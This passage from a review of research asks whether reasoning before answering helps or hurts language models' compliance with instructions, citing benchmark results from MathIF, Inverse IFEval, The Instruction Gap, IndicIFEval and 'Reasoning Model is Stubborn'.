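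To test the effect of training, the team tuned four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One method had the models imitate about 18,000 solutions written by QwQ-32B, and another used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, imitation cut the share of responses that met every condition from about 16% to 8%, while raising the average maths score from 13.6 to 23.1. Reinforcement learning alone cut compliance to 10.5% and raised the maths score to 28.4. Adding a small reward for separating the reasoning from the answer brought compliance back up to 14.5%.

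Before training, the other three models met all conditions in at most 10% of responses, and their rates fell by at most about 2 percentage points, or nine problems. The evidence that training does harm therefore comes mostly from one model. None of the training rewarded compliance, so even that model's loss may come from the narrow tuning data rather than from learning to reason.

### Longer reasoning

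In MathIF, responses with longer reasoning met fewer conditions. That alone is weak evidence that longer reasoning lowers compliance, because hard problems need more reasoning and the models also complied less on them.

Fu and colleagues therefore lengthened the reasoning on the same problems. Whenever R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The per-condition pass rate fell steadily as they increased the number of forced continuations from two to eight.

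When trained with a response limit of about 1,000 tokens, this model met all conditions in 19.1% of responses and averaged 28.7 on maths tests. When trained with a limit of about 8,000, it met all conditions in 14.3% and averaged 39.8.

The team then repeated the condition at the end of the reasoning, just before the final answer. For Qwen3-32B, this raised the share of responses meeting all conditions from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. As in MMMT-IF, a reminder restored much of the lost compliance.

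*When Thinking Fails* found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance. This may be compatible with the MathIF result, because MathIF allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens, while an ordinary model planning a cover letter may write only a few sentences of reasoning.

### Where reasoning models do better

Reasoning models generally do better than non-reasoning ones on the unconventional requests in *Inverse IFEval*. They can also get better at following ordinary instructions if their training rewards compliance.

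*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training of this kind. The researchers first found that step-by-step prompts helped little or made results worse, because ordinary models mostly paraphrased the instruction instead of working out how its parts fit together. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 for meeting every condition, a fraction of a point for meeting some, and −2 for meeting none. Across seven tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 11.74% and about matched one with 8 billion. But the training rewarded compliance directly, so the gain does not show how much the reasoning contributed.

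Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, tested 13 model set-ups on 600 business queries with detailed rules about tone, format and subject matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke rules 1,202 times with reasoning off and 1,094 times with it on, a reduction of 9%. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did best, with 660 violations. The results are more mixed than the paper's claim that reasoning models consistently did better. Claude Sonnet 4 had 731 violations without reasoning, while the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had 1,061. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the responses, and may have favoured its own.

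*IndicIFEval* (2026) tests instruction following in 14 Indic languages. Turning on reasoning raised the accuracy of most Qwen3 models by about 5 to 8 points. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, hardly benefited, but otherwise the gain did not clearly depend on size. Reasoning also narrowed the gap between English and the Indic languages, so part of the gain may come from better understanding of the language.

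### The same model with reasoning on and off

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, from June 2026, reports how often models met every condition in an English IFEval prompt under strict scoring. Reasoning before answering lowered this rate by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points in five Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. In Tencent's Hunyuan family, it raised the rate by 1.5 to 3.3 points in three models and did not change it in one.

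These averages are small, but many individual results changed. Between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass in each Qwen3 model, and 19% to 24% did in each Hunyuan model.

Compliance with five types of condition tended to improve with reasoning. Most of these involve counting or coordination across the response, such as a word count, the frequency of a letter or the first word of a particular paragraph. Compliance got worse for nine other types, including bans on commas, writing entirely in lowercase, exact endings and wrapping the response in quotation marks. Across Qwen3, the first group gained 5.3 points and the second lost 8.5.

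The study sorted the conditions into groups after looking at the Qwen3 results, so Qwen3 was bound to fit the pattern. Hunyuan is the better test because the groups were already fixed. All four Hunyuan models gained on the first group, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and lost on the second, by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

Part of the loss comes from longer final answers, which give the model more chances to use a forbidden comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the 8.5-point loss shrank to about 2 points. The smaller figure probably understates the effect of reasoning, because it leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the length most.

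Mentioning a condition in the reasoning was not enough to ensure compliance. For the counting and coordination group, the relevance of the reasoning to the condition barely correlated with success (about 0.02). Average relevance was higher in the 39 cases where reasoning turned a pass into a failure than in the 73 cases where it turned a failure into a pass.

### Noticing a default and reversing it

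Reasoning may help when a model has to notice and reverse its default answer, but hurt when it has to keep to a simple surface condition through a long text. This would reconcile these results, but it is a hypothesis, since none of these studies tests both cases on the same model.

Reasoning doesn't hurt compliance with every condition that applies to the whole text, since it improved compliance with word counts. The conditions it hurt are mostly ones that a single stray comma or capital letter can break. A model can plan an essay's length in advance, but planning does little to prevent a stray comma later.

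The evidence that reasoning before answering helps is limited. The largest gains on *Inverse IFEval* came from separately trained models, so the tuning data may explain them. Step-by-step prompts helped OpenAI's models follow flipped labels on inference tasks but did little on sentiment tasks. Farajidizaji and Raina switched reasoning off in all their tests of reversed answers, so their results don't show whether it helps.

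Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, provide evidence against the idea that reasoning before answering helps. They altered 84 mathematical problems and 80 puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. One puzzle changes the well-known rabbit-breeding problem, whose answer is the Fibonacci sequence, by making the rabbits permanently infertile. Qwen3-32B reinterpreted them as temporarily infertile and gave the usual sequence. The alterations change the facts of a problem rather than place demands on the output, but they still require the model to give up a learned answer.

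These are the percentages of altered puzzles that models solved:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |

The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the comparison is between short prompted reasoning and long trained reasoning. Jang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the early part of each response reflected the altered facts. For Qwen3-32B, the share of responses that did so rose from 84% to 96% with reasoning on, while accuracy fell by 30 points. The model's reasoning usually took account of the change at first and then dismissed it, sometimes as a typing error.

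Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. Telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors, in three different wordings, raised accuracy on the altered problems to between 36.0% and 42.6%, while accuracy on the originals stayed between 69.9% and 75.7%. These gains are uncertain because there were only 34 altered competition problems, but they suggest that some of the failures come from doubt about whether the user meant the unusual condition.
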